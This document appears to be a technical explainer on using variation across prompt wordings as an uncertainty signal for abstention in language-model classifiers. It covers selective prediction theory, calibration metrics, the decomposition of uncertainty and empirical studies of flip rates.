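# Prompt variance as a signal of uncertainty and a rule for abstention in language-model classifiers

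## Prompted classifiers, uncertainty and the choice to abstain

A language model can sort inputs into categories without any training for that task. A developer writes an instruction that names the categories, adds the input and reads the category from the model's output. This takes little work, but it makes the instruction's wording part of the classifier. Prompt variance is how much the scores or labels for one input differ when that wording changes but the task stays the same.

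A website might use a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to screen pictures before publishing them. The model gives each picture an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1, and the website blocks any picture that scores 0.5 or above. One version of the model's instruction begins "Binary safety decision required"; another begins "You are a safety classifier for multimodal inputs". Both use the same two labels. A photograph of a hunting knife might score 0.70 under the first version and 0.35 under the second, so it would be blocked under the first and published under the second, even though the picture and the model are the same. Both openings come from *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026), which tested 15 instructions on seven models. Differences this large were common in its results, where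 the 15 scores for a single input had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 on average, depending on the model and the dataset.

Such a swing can be treated as a sign of uncertainty and used to decide when to abstain. The filter scores every picture under several wordings, and if the scores vary widely, it withholds the decision and sends the picture to a person. This rule makes sense only if the pictures with widely varying scores are the ones the filter gets wrong. It should also find those errors better than signals that take less computation, such as a score close to 0.5. Separately, the variation shows that a decision depends on the wording, which an operator may want to know even when the decision is correct.

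### From instruction to label

The fixed wording around an input is a prompt template, and the set of templates that a developer tries on each input is a prompt pool. For a given template and input, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or word fragment that could come next in the text. Normally a softmax (exponentiate each logit, then divide by the sum) turns all of these into probabilities. The classifier instead keeps only the logits of the label tokens, here U for unsafe and S for safe, and applies the softmax to those two:

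p(U) = exp(z_U) / (exp(z_U) + exp(z_S))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns the score into a label.

Restricting the scores to two labels hides how much probability the model gave to everything else. p(U) and p(S) add up to one even if the most likely next token is a third word. Weng and colleagues found that the two labels together held over 99% of the probability on average in the Qwen3-VL models, but only 59% in Llama 3.2 on one of the two benchmarks. A score of 0.6 from Llama on that benchmark is therefore 60% of a little over half of the model's next-token probability.

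The alternative is to let the model write an answer and look for the label in the text. Developers have to do this when the model's provider does not expose probabilities. This method gives a label without a score, so variation across prompts has to be measured by counting disagreements. The model may also write a different label from the one its first-token probabilities favour. Weng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which written answers were more robust to rewording than first-token scores, with the largest advantage in models where the two conflicted most often. A result about prompt variance in first-token scores may therefore not hold for written labels.

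### Answering only some of the inputs

Selective prediction means answering the inputs whose uncertainty falls below a threshold and abstaining on the rest. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and states the optimal rule now named after him, which rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a fixed level. To derive the rule, suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of d. The average penalty for answering with the most likely label is one minus that label's probability, so answering is better when the probability exceeds 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works this out for two labels. With d = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive label is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2,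 and rejects everything between, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of such an optimal system.

Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but a prompted classifier has only the model's scores, which may be far from the true probabilities. His rule also deals only with ambiguity, where the right label for an input is itself in doubt. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity from novelty, where an input lies far from anything in the training data and the classifier may still be confident.

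The current vocabulary comes largely from El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that determines whether to release the prediction. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and risk is the average loss on those inputs. When every mistake counts equally, risk is the retained error, which is the error rate among the answers given. Lowering coverage usually lowers retained error, and El-Yaniv and Wiener named this the risk-coverage trade-off.

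One strategy for abstaining is to consult all the hypotheses in a class that fit the training data perfectly, and reject any input on which they disagree. The remaining answers are certain to be correct, and El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with that certainty can answer more inputs. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true hypothesis is among those consulted, so any unanimous answer must be correct. The guarantee does not extend to agreement among prompts, because a prompt pool may contain no template that gives the right label for a given input.

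*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the framework to deep networks. Its method takes a trained classifier and any confidence score, then searches for a threshold that keeps the error below a chosen target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it guaranteed an error of at most 1% with 99.9% probability while answering more than 78% of the test images. The paper also compared two confidence scores. The first, which resembles prompt variance, is the variance of the winning class's output over many runs of the same image, with random units in the network switched off each time. The second is the highest softmax output from a single run. The two did about equally well on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the variance score did worse despite needing many more passes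 through the network. At 60% coverage, its error was more than 20%, compared with 10% for the single-run score.

To see how such comparisons work, suppose a classifier labels ten inputs and gets three wrong. An uncertainty signal ranks the inputs from most to least certain, and the errors are ranked fourth, eighth and tenth. The classifier then abstains on one input at a time, starting with the least certain.

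| Inputs answered | Coverage | Errors among them | Retained error | Retained error with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 3 or fewer | 30% or less | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Plotting retained error against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Retained error need not fall steadily as coverage drops. Here it rises when going from nine answers to eight, because the withheld answer was correct. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the retained error over coverages, and lower is better. A plain average over the ten possible coverages is 15.3% for this signal and 6.5% for a perfect ranking. Withholding answers at random would leave a retained error of 30% on average at every coverage.

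The result depends on the range of coverages. Between 90% and 100% coverage, the signal in the table is indistinguishable from a perfect one, and it does worse only below 90%. Weng and colleagues report AURC for two ranges, from 50% coverage upwards and from 90% upwards, and values from different ranges are not comparable.

### What a small abstention budget can buy

Simple bookkeeping fixes how much abstention can achieve. Let e be the classifier's overall error rate, c its coverage and e_a the error rate among the withheld inputs. The withheld inputs take their errors with them, and the remaining errors fall on a smaller number of answers:

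retained error = (e − (1 − c) × e_a) / c

Suppose the filter classifies 1,000 pictures with an error rate of 28%, and the operator can send 100 of them to a reviewer. Suppose also that the uncertainty signal is good, so that half of those 100 are mistakes. The withheld group then contains 50 of the 280 errors, and the other 230 remain among the 900 published decisions, an error rate of 25.6%. Errors are nearly twice as common in the withheld group as overall, but the error rate on published decisions has dropped by only 2.4 percentage points, and the reviewer has looked at 50 pictures that the filter classified correctly.

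Rearranging the formula shows why. The reduction in error equals (1 − c)/c times the difference between e_a and e, and at 90% coverage (1 − c)/c is one ninth. Even if every withheld input were misclassified, the error rate would fall only to 20%. With two labels, an error rate of 50% among the withheld inputs is close to the most one can hope for, because if the signal picked out a group in which well over half the labels were wrong, swapping those labels would give a better classifier than abstaining.

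Larger budgets reduce the retained error more. At 70% coverage the factor is three sevenths, and if half of the withheld inputs were still errors, the retained error would be 18.6%. But in practice e_a tends to fall as the budget grows, because the classifier withholds the most suspicious inputs first. So even when prompt variance is clearly associated with error, whether abstaining on it is worthwhile depends on the budget and on which inputs another signal would have withheld under the same budget.

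### Ranking, calibration and likelihood

Abstention depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point in defence of softmax outputs, which may be poor probability estimates but still work well for choosing which answers to withhold. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the ten-input example, the signal correctly orders 16 of the 21 pairs of one error and one correct answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

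A score is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the labels given 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups inputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. In their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat ranking and calibration as separate ways to improve a confidence estimate.

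A third measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to an input's true label. At 90% confidence, the NLL is 0.11 for a correct answer and 2.30 for a wrong one. At 99% confidence, the NLL for a wrong answer rises to 4.61.

These measures can disagree even on ten inputs. Suppose a classifier gets seven right and three wrong and reports 70% confidence on each. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.61, but its confidence is useless for abstention because all ten inputs tie, so any choice of which to withhold is random. If it instead reports 99% on the seven correct answers and 98% on the three errors, the ranking is perfect, and withholding the three least confident answers removes every mistake. However, average confidence then exceeds accuracy by almost 29 percentage points, and the NLL nearly doubles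 to 1.18.

A classifier can have low calibration error without being able to tell unsafe pictures from safe ones. As a control, Weng and colleagues gave every picture an unsafe score of 0.403, the share of unsafe pictures in their training data. This constant score had an ECE of 0.022 on one benchmark and 0.026 on the other, much lower than the 0.109 and 0.163 for the averaged scores of the actual models. But its AUROC, which measures how well scores separate unsafe pictures from safe ones, was 0.5 by construction, while the averaged model scores reached 0.731.

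NLL can also be misleading when used to choose a template. Weng and colleagues picked the template with the lowest NLL on training data for each model, and for two of the seven models that template ranked unsafe pictures below safe ones more often than not, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37. For one of the two, Qwen3-VL-8B, the chosen template mislabelled 59% of the training pictures, against 31% for a typical template. It still had the lowest NLL because it rarely produced high confidence. NLL penalises confident errors most heavily, and only 29% of this template's errors had a confidence above 0.9, against 71% for a typical template.

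Recalibration, a common remedy for overconfident scores, does little for abstention for the same reason. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that a strictly increasing adjustment of the confidence score preserves the order of the inputs, so at any given coverage the classifier abstains on the same inputs as before. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, can change this order when there are many classes, but not when there are only two, because confidence then depends only on the size of a single logit difference. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but left selective performance about the same. Ensembles of five separately trained networks changed the order of the inputs and improved selective performance.

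### Better abstentions or a better classifier

Retained error can also fall because the classifier makes fewer mistakes, even if it is no better at choosing what to withhold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much this matters in question answering. The study compared two approaches. The first trains the model to decline questions; the main example, TruthRL, rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and an error with −1. The second leaves the model unchanged and withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold.

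A fair comparison has to fix the coverage. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more correct answers, and neither fact shows which abstains better, since the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. They therefore set the threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions, and split the resulting error into parts. Their equation is the budget formula with one more term:

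retained error = (e − (1 − c) × e_a) / c − g

Here e is the starting model's error rate, and e_a is its error rate on the withheld questions. The new term g is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. For a threshold on an unchanged model, g is zero.

Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL had the lower error on average, but it was hardly better at choosing when to abstain. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the starting model had got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings spread. A threshold on a weaker confidence signal, the average log-probability of the answer, reached only 59.5%, so a comparison against that signal alone would have made TruthRL seem much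 better at abstaining. Against semantic entropy, TruthRL's remaining advantage was g, which averaged 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models purely for accuracy and then applied a threshold, using a small classifier fitted to the models' internal activations as the confidence signal. This approach beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons.

In the same study, accuracy training lowered AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence signal, but AUROC got worse in many of those 28. AURC improves when a classifier makes fewer errors as well as when its confidence signal better separates correct answers from errors. A lower AURC therefore does not show which of two systems has the better uncertainty signal if their predictions differ.

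Rabanser and Papernot approach the problem from the other end, by asking how far a selective classifier falls short of a perfect one. A perfect selector accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the selector makes no errors up to coverage a, and beyond that its accuracy is a divided by the coverage, which is the right-hand column of the table above. Rabanser and Papernot bound the distance from this ideal by a sum of five terms:

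- noise in the labels themselves, which no method can remove
- the limits of the model, which may be too weak to find the best decision rule
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
- chance variation from a finite test set
- imperfect training, and differences between training data and the data met in use

In their experiments on synthetic data and image sets, noisier labels and weaker models both increased the distance considerably. The terms can interact, and their contributions cannot always be separated. Still, if the predictions and test data stay the same, a different uncertainty signal can help only by selecting a better set of inputs to accept.

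This matters for prompt variance in particular because a developer who measures it by scoring each input under 15 templates can also average those scores. Weng and colleagues found that the average had a lower NLL than even the best single template in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A filter that moves from one template to 15, predicts from the average and abstains when the scores vary widely may well improve on the old filter even if the variation carries no information about errors. Weng and colleagues avoid this confusion by comparing all abstention signals on the same predictions, those of the averaged score, so that the signals differ only in which inputs they withhold.

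## What the variation across prompts measures

To compute the prompt variance of a picture, a developer fixes K templates, runs the model once with each and records the K scores p_1, …, p_K. Of the 15 templates that Weng and colleagues used, five ask for the label alone, five allow a short explanation after it, and five allow a continuation in a set format. All 15 require the label as the first token, so every score comes from the same position in the output. The mean score and the standard deviation are

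m = (p_1 + … + p_K) / K

s = √( [(p_1 − m)² + … + (p_K − m)²] / K )

and the prompt variance is s². Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which changes every value by the same factor and leaves the ranking of inputs as it was.

The scores count only the two label tokens, so part of their spread might come from changes in how much probability the model gives to other tokens. Weng and colleagues checked this by recomputing the spread with the unsafe token's probability taken over the whole vocabulary. The two measures of spread ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with a median rank correlation of 0.97 across models and benchmarks.

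### Measures for scores and measures for labels

When the model returns only labels, there are two ways to count disagreements. The flip rate compares each reworded prompt with a chosen base prompt, and the disagreement rate compares all the prompts with the most common label:

flip rate = (reworded prompts whose label differs from the base prompt's) / (reworded prompts)

disagreement rate = 1 − (prompts giving the most common label) / K

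The flip rate and the disagreement rate can differ widely. If the base prompt is the only one of 15 to label a picture unsafe, the flip rate is 100% and the disagreement rate is 7%. The flip rate suits an operator who already uses one prompt and wants to know how stable that prompt's labels are.

Counting labels also ignores how far apart the scores are. At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give different labels even though they are nearly equal, while 0.55 and 0.99 give the same label.

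Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two more measures, for classifiers with any number of labels. Let m_c(x) be the probability of label c for input x, averaged over the prompts, and let C be the number of labels. Sensitivity is the entropy of these averages divided by its largest possible value:

sensitivity(x) = −[m_1 ln m_1 + … + m_C ln m_C] / ln C

Consistency compares two inputs, x and x′, that have the same true label:

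consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ [ |m_1(x) − m_1(x′)| + … + |m_C(x) − m_C(x′)| ]

The measure equals 1 when the averaged predictions for the two inputs are identical. Forming the pairs requires true labels, so a developer can use the measure to study a labelled test set but not to decide whether to abstain on a new input.

| Measure | What it needs | Zero when | Highest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Label probabilities | Every prompt gives the same score | Half the prompts give 0 and half give 1 |
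| Flip rate | Labels and a base prompt | Every rewording keeps the base label | Every rewording changes it |
| Disagreement rate | Labels | All prompts give one label | The prompts split evenly between the labels |
| Sensitivity | Labels or probabilities | Every prompt gives one label with certainty | The averaged prediction is even across labels |
| Consistency | Labels or probabilities, and the true labels | The two averaged predictions do not overlap | The two averaged predictions are identical |

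Errica and colleagues ran four models with 30 phrasings of each task description, at temperature zero, which makes the output nearly deterministic. Each phrasing then yields one label, and m_c is the share of phrasings that gave label c, so sensitivity is high only when the phrasings disagree. If the developer puts probabilities into the same formula instead, sensitivity can be high even when rewording changes nothing. For example, a model that gives 0.5 to each of two labels under every prompt has a sensitivity of 1.

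One of their demonstrations used TREC, a set of questions that the model sorts by the kind of answer they call for. The ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive all asked for dates. For the question about when the Hindenburg crashed, Llama 3 chose the correct class, "Number", with only 17 of the 30 phrasings. After the researchers added a sentence saying that questions about dates belong to that class, it chose correctly with 29, and the sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.08. But low sensitivity doesn't guarantee accuracy. On a seven-class set of scientific papers, Llama 3's average sensitivity with the simplest prompt was only 0.04, but its F1 score, which on a task like this is essentially its accuracy, was 0.63.

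### Prompt variance as one part of the total

Suppose someone picks one of the K templates at random and then draws a label at random, using the probability that the model gave under that template. The overall chance of drawing "unsafe" is m. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, the variance of the draw is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when m is 0.5 and falls to zero as m approaches 0 or 1. This total splits into two parts:

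m(1 − m) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + s²

Adding the two terms proves this. The average of p_k(1 − p_k) is m minus the average of p_k², and s² is the average of p_k² minus m². The averages of p_k² cancel, leaving m − m². *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) derives the same split from the law of total variance for any classifier whose probabilities are themselves uncertain.

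The average of p_k(1 − p_k) is the within-prompt uncertainty, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is under a typical template. The prompt variance is the uncertainty added by disagreement between templates. Entropy of the mean, −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m), depends only on m. Like the total uncertainty, m(1 − m), it is highest at m = 0.5 and falls off equally on both sides, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the total. Prompt variance ranks them by only one part of that total.

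If each prompt returns only a label, every p_k is 0 or 1 and the within-prompt part is zero, so the variance equals m(1 − m). With two labels, the variance, the disagreement rate and the entropy of the vote shares then all rank inputs in the same order. The choice between variance and entropy matters only when the developer has scores.

Entropy has a decomposition of its own. Writing H(p) for the entropy of a two-label prediction with probability p,

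H(m) = average of H(p_k) + I

where I is the mutual information between template and label: how much uncertainty about the drawn label would disappear, on average, if one learned which template produced it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the equivalent form for a finite set of predictors, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) from each prediction to their mean.

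Mutual information usually behaves much like the variance. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) explains that the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. But the two measures can rank inputs differently. If half the prompts give a picture a probability of 0.45 and half give it 0.55, the variance is 0.0025 and the mutual information is 0.005. If half give it 0.01 and half give it 0.09, the variance falls to 0.0016 but the mutual information rises to 0.019, because a ninefold change in a small probability counts for more on a logarithmic scale.

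In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) trace the choice between variance and entropy to the penalty for errors. Variance is the expected squared error of the best guess, and entropy is the expected negative log-likelihood of the best probability forecast.

### What a high or low variance implies

The within-prompt part cannot be negative, so s² cannot exceed m(1 − m). A standard deviation of 0.4 requires a mean between 0.2 and 0.8, and the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, requires a mean of exactly 0.5. The bound is looser at more ordinary values. A standard deviation of 0.30, the top of the range of averages that Weng and colleagues found, allows any mean from 0.1 to 0.9. A standard deviation of zero is compatible with every mean.

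The softmax ties variance to the mean more closely than the bound alone does. Suppose rewording the prompt moves the difference between the two label logits up or down by 1. If the difference starts at 0, the scores become 0.73 and 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If it starts at 4, they become 0.99 and 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The same shift in the logits therefore produces a standard deviation more than ten times as large near the threshold. Pictures with middling scores will tend to show high prompt variance even if rewording shifts their logits no more than it does for other pictures. Researchers who find more errors among high-variance inputs have to check whether the mean score would have identified the same inputs.

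Another part of the association follows from arithmetic. If 15 prompts split nine to six on a picture, at least six of the 15 labels are wrong whichever label is true. The error rate of the individual prompts on a picture can never be lower than their disagreement rate, so the two rates will rise together to some extent in any dataset. This lower limit does not apply to the averaged prediction, which can be right on every picture that splits the prompts.

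Four hypothetical pictures show how differently variance and entropy can rank the same inputs. Each picture has 15 scores. The last picture is safe, so the model is confidently wrong about it under every prompt.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Within-prompt part | Prompt variance | Total, m(1 − m) | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.2496 | 0 | 0.2496 | 0.692 |
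| Nine at 0.95, six at 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.0475 | 0.1944 | 0.2419 | 0.677 |
| Twelve at 0.95, three at 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.0475 | 0.1296 | 0.1771 | 0.539 |
| All at 0.97 (wrong) | 0.97 | 0 | 0.0291 | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.135 |

By variance, the nine–six picture is the most uncertain, the twelve–three picture is second, and the 0.52 and 0.97 pictures tie for last. By entropy, the order from most to least uncertain is 0.52, nine–six, twelve–three and 0.97.

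If the website can send two of the four pictures to a reviewer, a variance rule sends the two split pictures and accepts the decision on the 0.52 picture, which it ranks among the safest even though it is close to a coin toss. An entropy rule sends the 0.52 picture and the nine–six picture. Neither rule sends the 0.97 picture, which the model confidently gets wrong. If the mean scores are accurate probabilities, the chance of error is 48% for the 0.52 picture, 41% for the nine–six picture and 23% for the twelve–three picture, which favours entropy. But the scores may not be accurate, and only tests on labelled data can show which rule removes more errors.

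Variance across prompts shows how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between templates rather than indecision within each one. The 0.52 and nine–six pictures have almost the same total uncertainty, but under any single template the model is undecided about the 0.52 picture and firmly decided about the nine–six picture. An operator who uses only one template would see a confident score for the nine–six picture and would not know that another wording reverses it.

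### Whether prompt variance measures a lack of knowledge

Researchers often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as a model learns from more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the task and does not shrink. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this division to paraphrased questions, calling the variation between paraphrases epistemic and the average uncertainty within each paraphrase aleatoric. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, similarly treats variance across prompts as a proxy for "epistemic instability". However, it measures the variance of the model's average token entropy and samples one completion at random for each prompt, so both the wording and random sampling contribute to the variance.

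Treating disagreement as a sign of model uncertainty comes from work on ensembles of separately trained networks. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain the rationale in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. Training pushes every network towards the true distribution of labels. If all of them reach it, they agree, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the task. If they fail to reach it, they settle on different solutions and disagree. This rationale does not carry over to rewording a prompt, because all K templates query the same weights, and a gap in the training data can affect every one of them in the same way.

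The algebra also doesn't determine which term is aleatoric and which is epistemic, because the identity holds for any K probabilities. Hou and colleagues applied the entropy version to inputs instead of networks. Given an ambiguous question such as "Who is the president of this country?", their method generates several clarifications, each naming a different country, and compares the model's answers. They called the variation between inputs aleatoric, because it reflects ambiguity in the question, and tentatively treated the average within-input entropy as epistemic. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (*Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, 2024) varied the worked examples in the prompt and assigned the names in the same way, which is the reverse of Cox and colleagues' usage. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, 2026) used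 paraphrases, as Cox and colleagues did, but called the resulting disagreement "input ambiguity".

The epistemic reading also depends on the make-up of the prompt pool. Cox and colleagues assume that all phrasings of a question are equally likely, whereas Errica and colleagues describe the distribution over equivalent prompts as unknown and not uniform. The nine–six and twelve–three pictures above could be the same picture, scored by two developers who use the same two styles of instruction in different proportions. The supposedly epistemic part would then be 0.19 for one developer and 0.13 for the other, even though the model's knowledge is the same. Weng and colleagues found that, on average, 87% of the variance in their pools lay among templates with the same output format and 13% between formats. They make a similar reservation, presenting this split as a description of the templates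 they tested.

A model can also lack knowledge when its output does not vary across prompts. It may give 0.52 under every template because it has never learned to recognise the object in the picture, and the decomposition then attributes its ignorance to noise in the task. When it gives a wrong 0.97 every time, both parts of the decomposition are small. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead uses a model's disagreement with other models to detect its limitations, but warns that this can also understate them if the models share training data or architectural biases.

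The few available experiments fit the reading poorly. In the TREC example, one added sentence removed most of the disagreement over the Hindenburg question without any new training. The sentence supplied a definition that the original instruction had left out, so the disagreement looks more like a result of ambiguity in the task than of ignorance of the world. Hou and colleagues tested the other half of the reading, that the average entropy within each prompt measures noise in the task, by varying the worked examples given to ChatGPT. That entropy should have been much higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, but the difference was very small.

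Taparia and colleagues compared paraphrasing the prompt with modifying the model, which they did by training small sets of added weights from five random seeds. On trivia questions put to Gemma 3 27B, disagreement among five paraphrases identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, while disagreement among the five modified models did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about what the model knows, since the modified models may share most of its gaps in knowledge. But it doesn't support using paraphrases as a low-compute substitute for an ensemble of models.

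Researchers dispute the epistemic label even for real ensembles. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures "divergence or conflict" more than ignorance. It is only 0.28 bits when the predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, but reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of them are 0 and half are 1. Variance likewise rises from 0.08 for the even spread to its maximum of 0.25 for the split. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate. "Between-prompt" and "within-prompt" are safer names because they describe what the developer computed without assuming what caused it.

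### How many prompts the estimate needs

With three rewordings, the flip rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. It therefore sorts a thousand pictures into only four groups and can't rank the pictures within a group. With 15 prompts and two labels, the disagreement rate has eight possible values, and all the pictures that get the same label from every prompt still tie. If an operator wants to withhold exactly 10% of the pictures, the cut-off will often fall inside a group of ties. Weng and colleagues break ties by the order of the inputs in the dataset, which has nothing to do with uncertainty.

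Scores produce fewer exact ties, but a small pool of templates can still miss the variation. Suppose a developer uses only three of the 15 templates for the twelve–three picture. Of the 455 possible sets of three, 221 contain only templates that agree, so a randomly chosen set gives a standard deviation of zero 49% of the time. For the nine–six picture, the figure is 23%.

The ranking is therefore less reliable with few rewordings. If one picture's label flips under 10% of all possible rewordings and another's flips under 30%, three randomly chosen rewordings per picture rank the two correctly 53% of the time, tie them 36% of the time and reverse them 11% of the time. Fifteen rewordings per picture rank them correctly 88% of the time.

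Small pools also understate the variance. If the developer draws K prompts at random from a large population of wordings, s² is on average (K − 1)/K times the variance across that population, or two thirds of it when K is 3. The factor is the same for every input, so it does not change their expected order, but an abstention threshold tuned with three prompts will be too low for a pool of 15.

Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles of five to ten networks systematically undersample unlikely predictions, and small pools of prompts have the same problem. If one wording in 20 reverses a label, a random pool of 15 wordings has a 46% chance of including none that do.

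Errica and colleagues used 30 phrasings after finding that more did not change their results significantly. However, their main results are averages over whole datasets, and these averages stabilize with fewer prompts than the single-input values that abstention relies on. Even 30 phrasings were not enough to distinguish Llama 3's consistency on TREC from that of a random predictor. They also used language models to write the phrasings, and acknowledge that this source may be biased. Adding more phrasings from a biased source makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

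## Evidence that prompt-sensitive predictions are more often wrong

The simplest test of prompt variance is to reword the prompt and check whether the predictions that change are wrong more often than the rest. Several groups ran versions of this test between 2022 and 2025 and generally found that sensitive predictions are less reliable. Their models came out between 2020 and 2024, so most of the numbers below describe older models. Only the earliest of these studies used sensitivity to decide when to withhold a classifier's predictions, while the later ones mostly measured calibration or how well a confidence score ranked answers to questions.

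### Flipped labels in few-shot classifiers

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, tested two open models from 2021, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. Each prompt contained an instruction, four labelled examples and the input to classify. The ten datasets covered sentiment, emotion, topics and question answering. For each input, the researchers computed the flip rate, with the original prompt as the base, and they altered the prompts in three ways:

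- replacing the instruction with others that people had written for the same task, about seven per task
- altering the instruction automatically, with ten versions that dropped 20% of the tokens at random and ten from a paraphrasing model
- changing the order of the four examples

Before looking for errors, the study had to correct for label bias, a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the input, because this bias can hide prompt sensitivity. Suppose the picture filter's logit difference is 3 too low for every picture, and rewording the prompt moves it up or down by 1. A picture that should score 0.5 then scores between 0.02 and 0.12, and every prompt labels it safe. The flip rate is zero only because the filter calls nearly everything safe. Something like this happened on WikiQA, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. Changing the human-written instruction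 flipped 1% of GPT-J's labels and almost none of GPT-Neo's. After the correction for label bias, it flipped 45% and 36%.

Chen and colleagues tried two corrections. Contextual calibration gives the model a prompt with an empty or meaningless input, such as "N/A", and rescales the label probabilities so that each label is equally likely for that input. Prototypical calibration runs the model on 1,000 unlabelled inputs, sorts the outputs into clusters, matches each cluster to a label and then labels new inputs by cluster. Prototypical calibration, which they used for their main results, raised flip rates by 99% on average. But the increase depends heavily on the method. For GPT-J under automatic alterations, the average flip rate rose from 0.12 to 0.33 with prototypical calibration but only to 0.16 with contextual calibration, so the clustering may account for part of the rise.

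After prototypical calibration, the flip rate and accuracy had these correlations:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-J, ten datasets | GPT-Neo, ten datasets | GPT-J, WikiQA | GPT-Neo, WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written instructions | −0.39 | −0.39 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| Automatic alterations | −0.38 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Order of examples | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.09 | −0.33 |

For a hypothetical classifier that is 60% accurate overall and sensitive to the prompt on half of its inputs, a correlation of −0.39 would mean 79% accuracy on the stable half and 41% on the sensitive half. That is a large difference, but many stable predictions would still be wrong and many sensitive ones would be correct.

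Correlations for individual datasets vary widely around these averages. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the correlation for GPT-J reached −0.82 when the order of the examples changed. The correlations also depended on how the labels were corrected. With human-written instructions, GPT-J's correlation on DBPedia was −0.11 before prototypical calibration and −0.55 after it. On WikiQA, correction moved the correlations in opposite directions. GPT-J's went from 0.04 to −0.34 with contextual calibration, while GPT-Neo's for the order of examples went from −0.33 to +0.21. A developer can't assume that a correlation found on other tasks will hold on a new one, or that it will remain after a change in how the labels are corrected.

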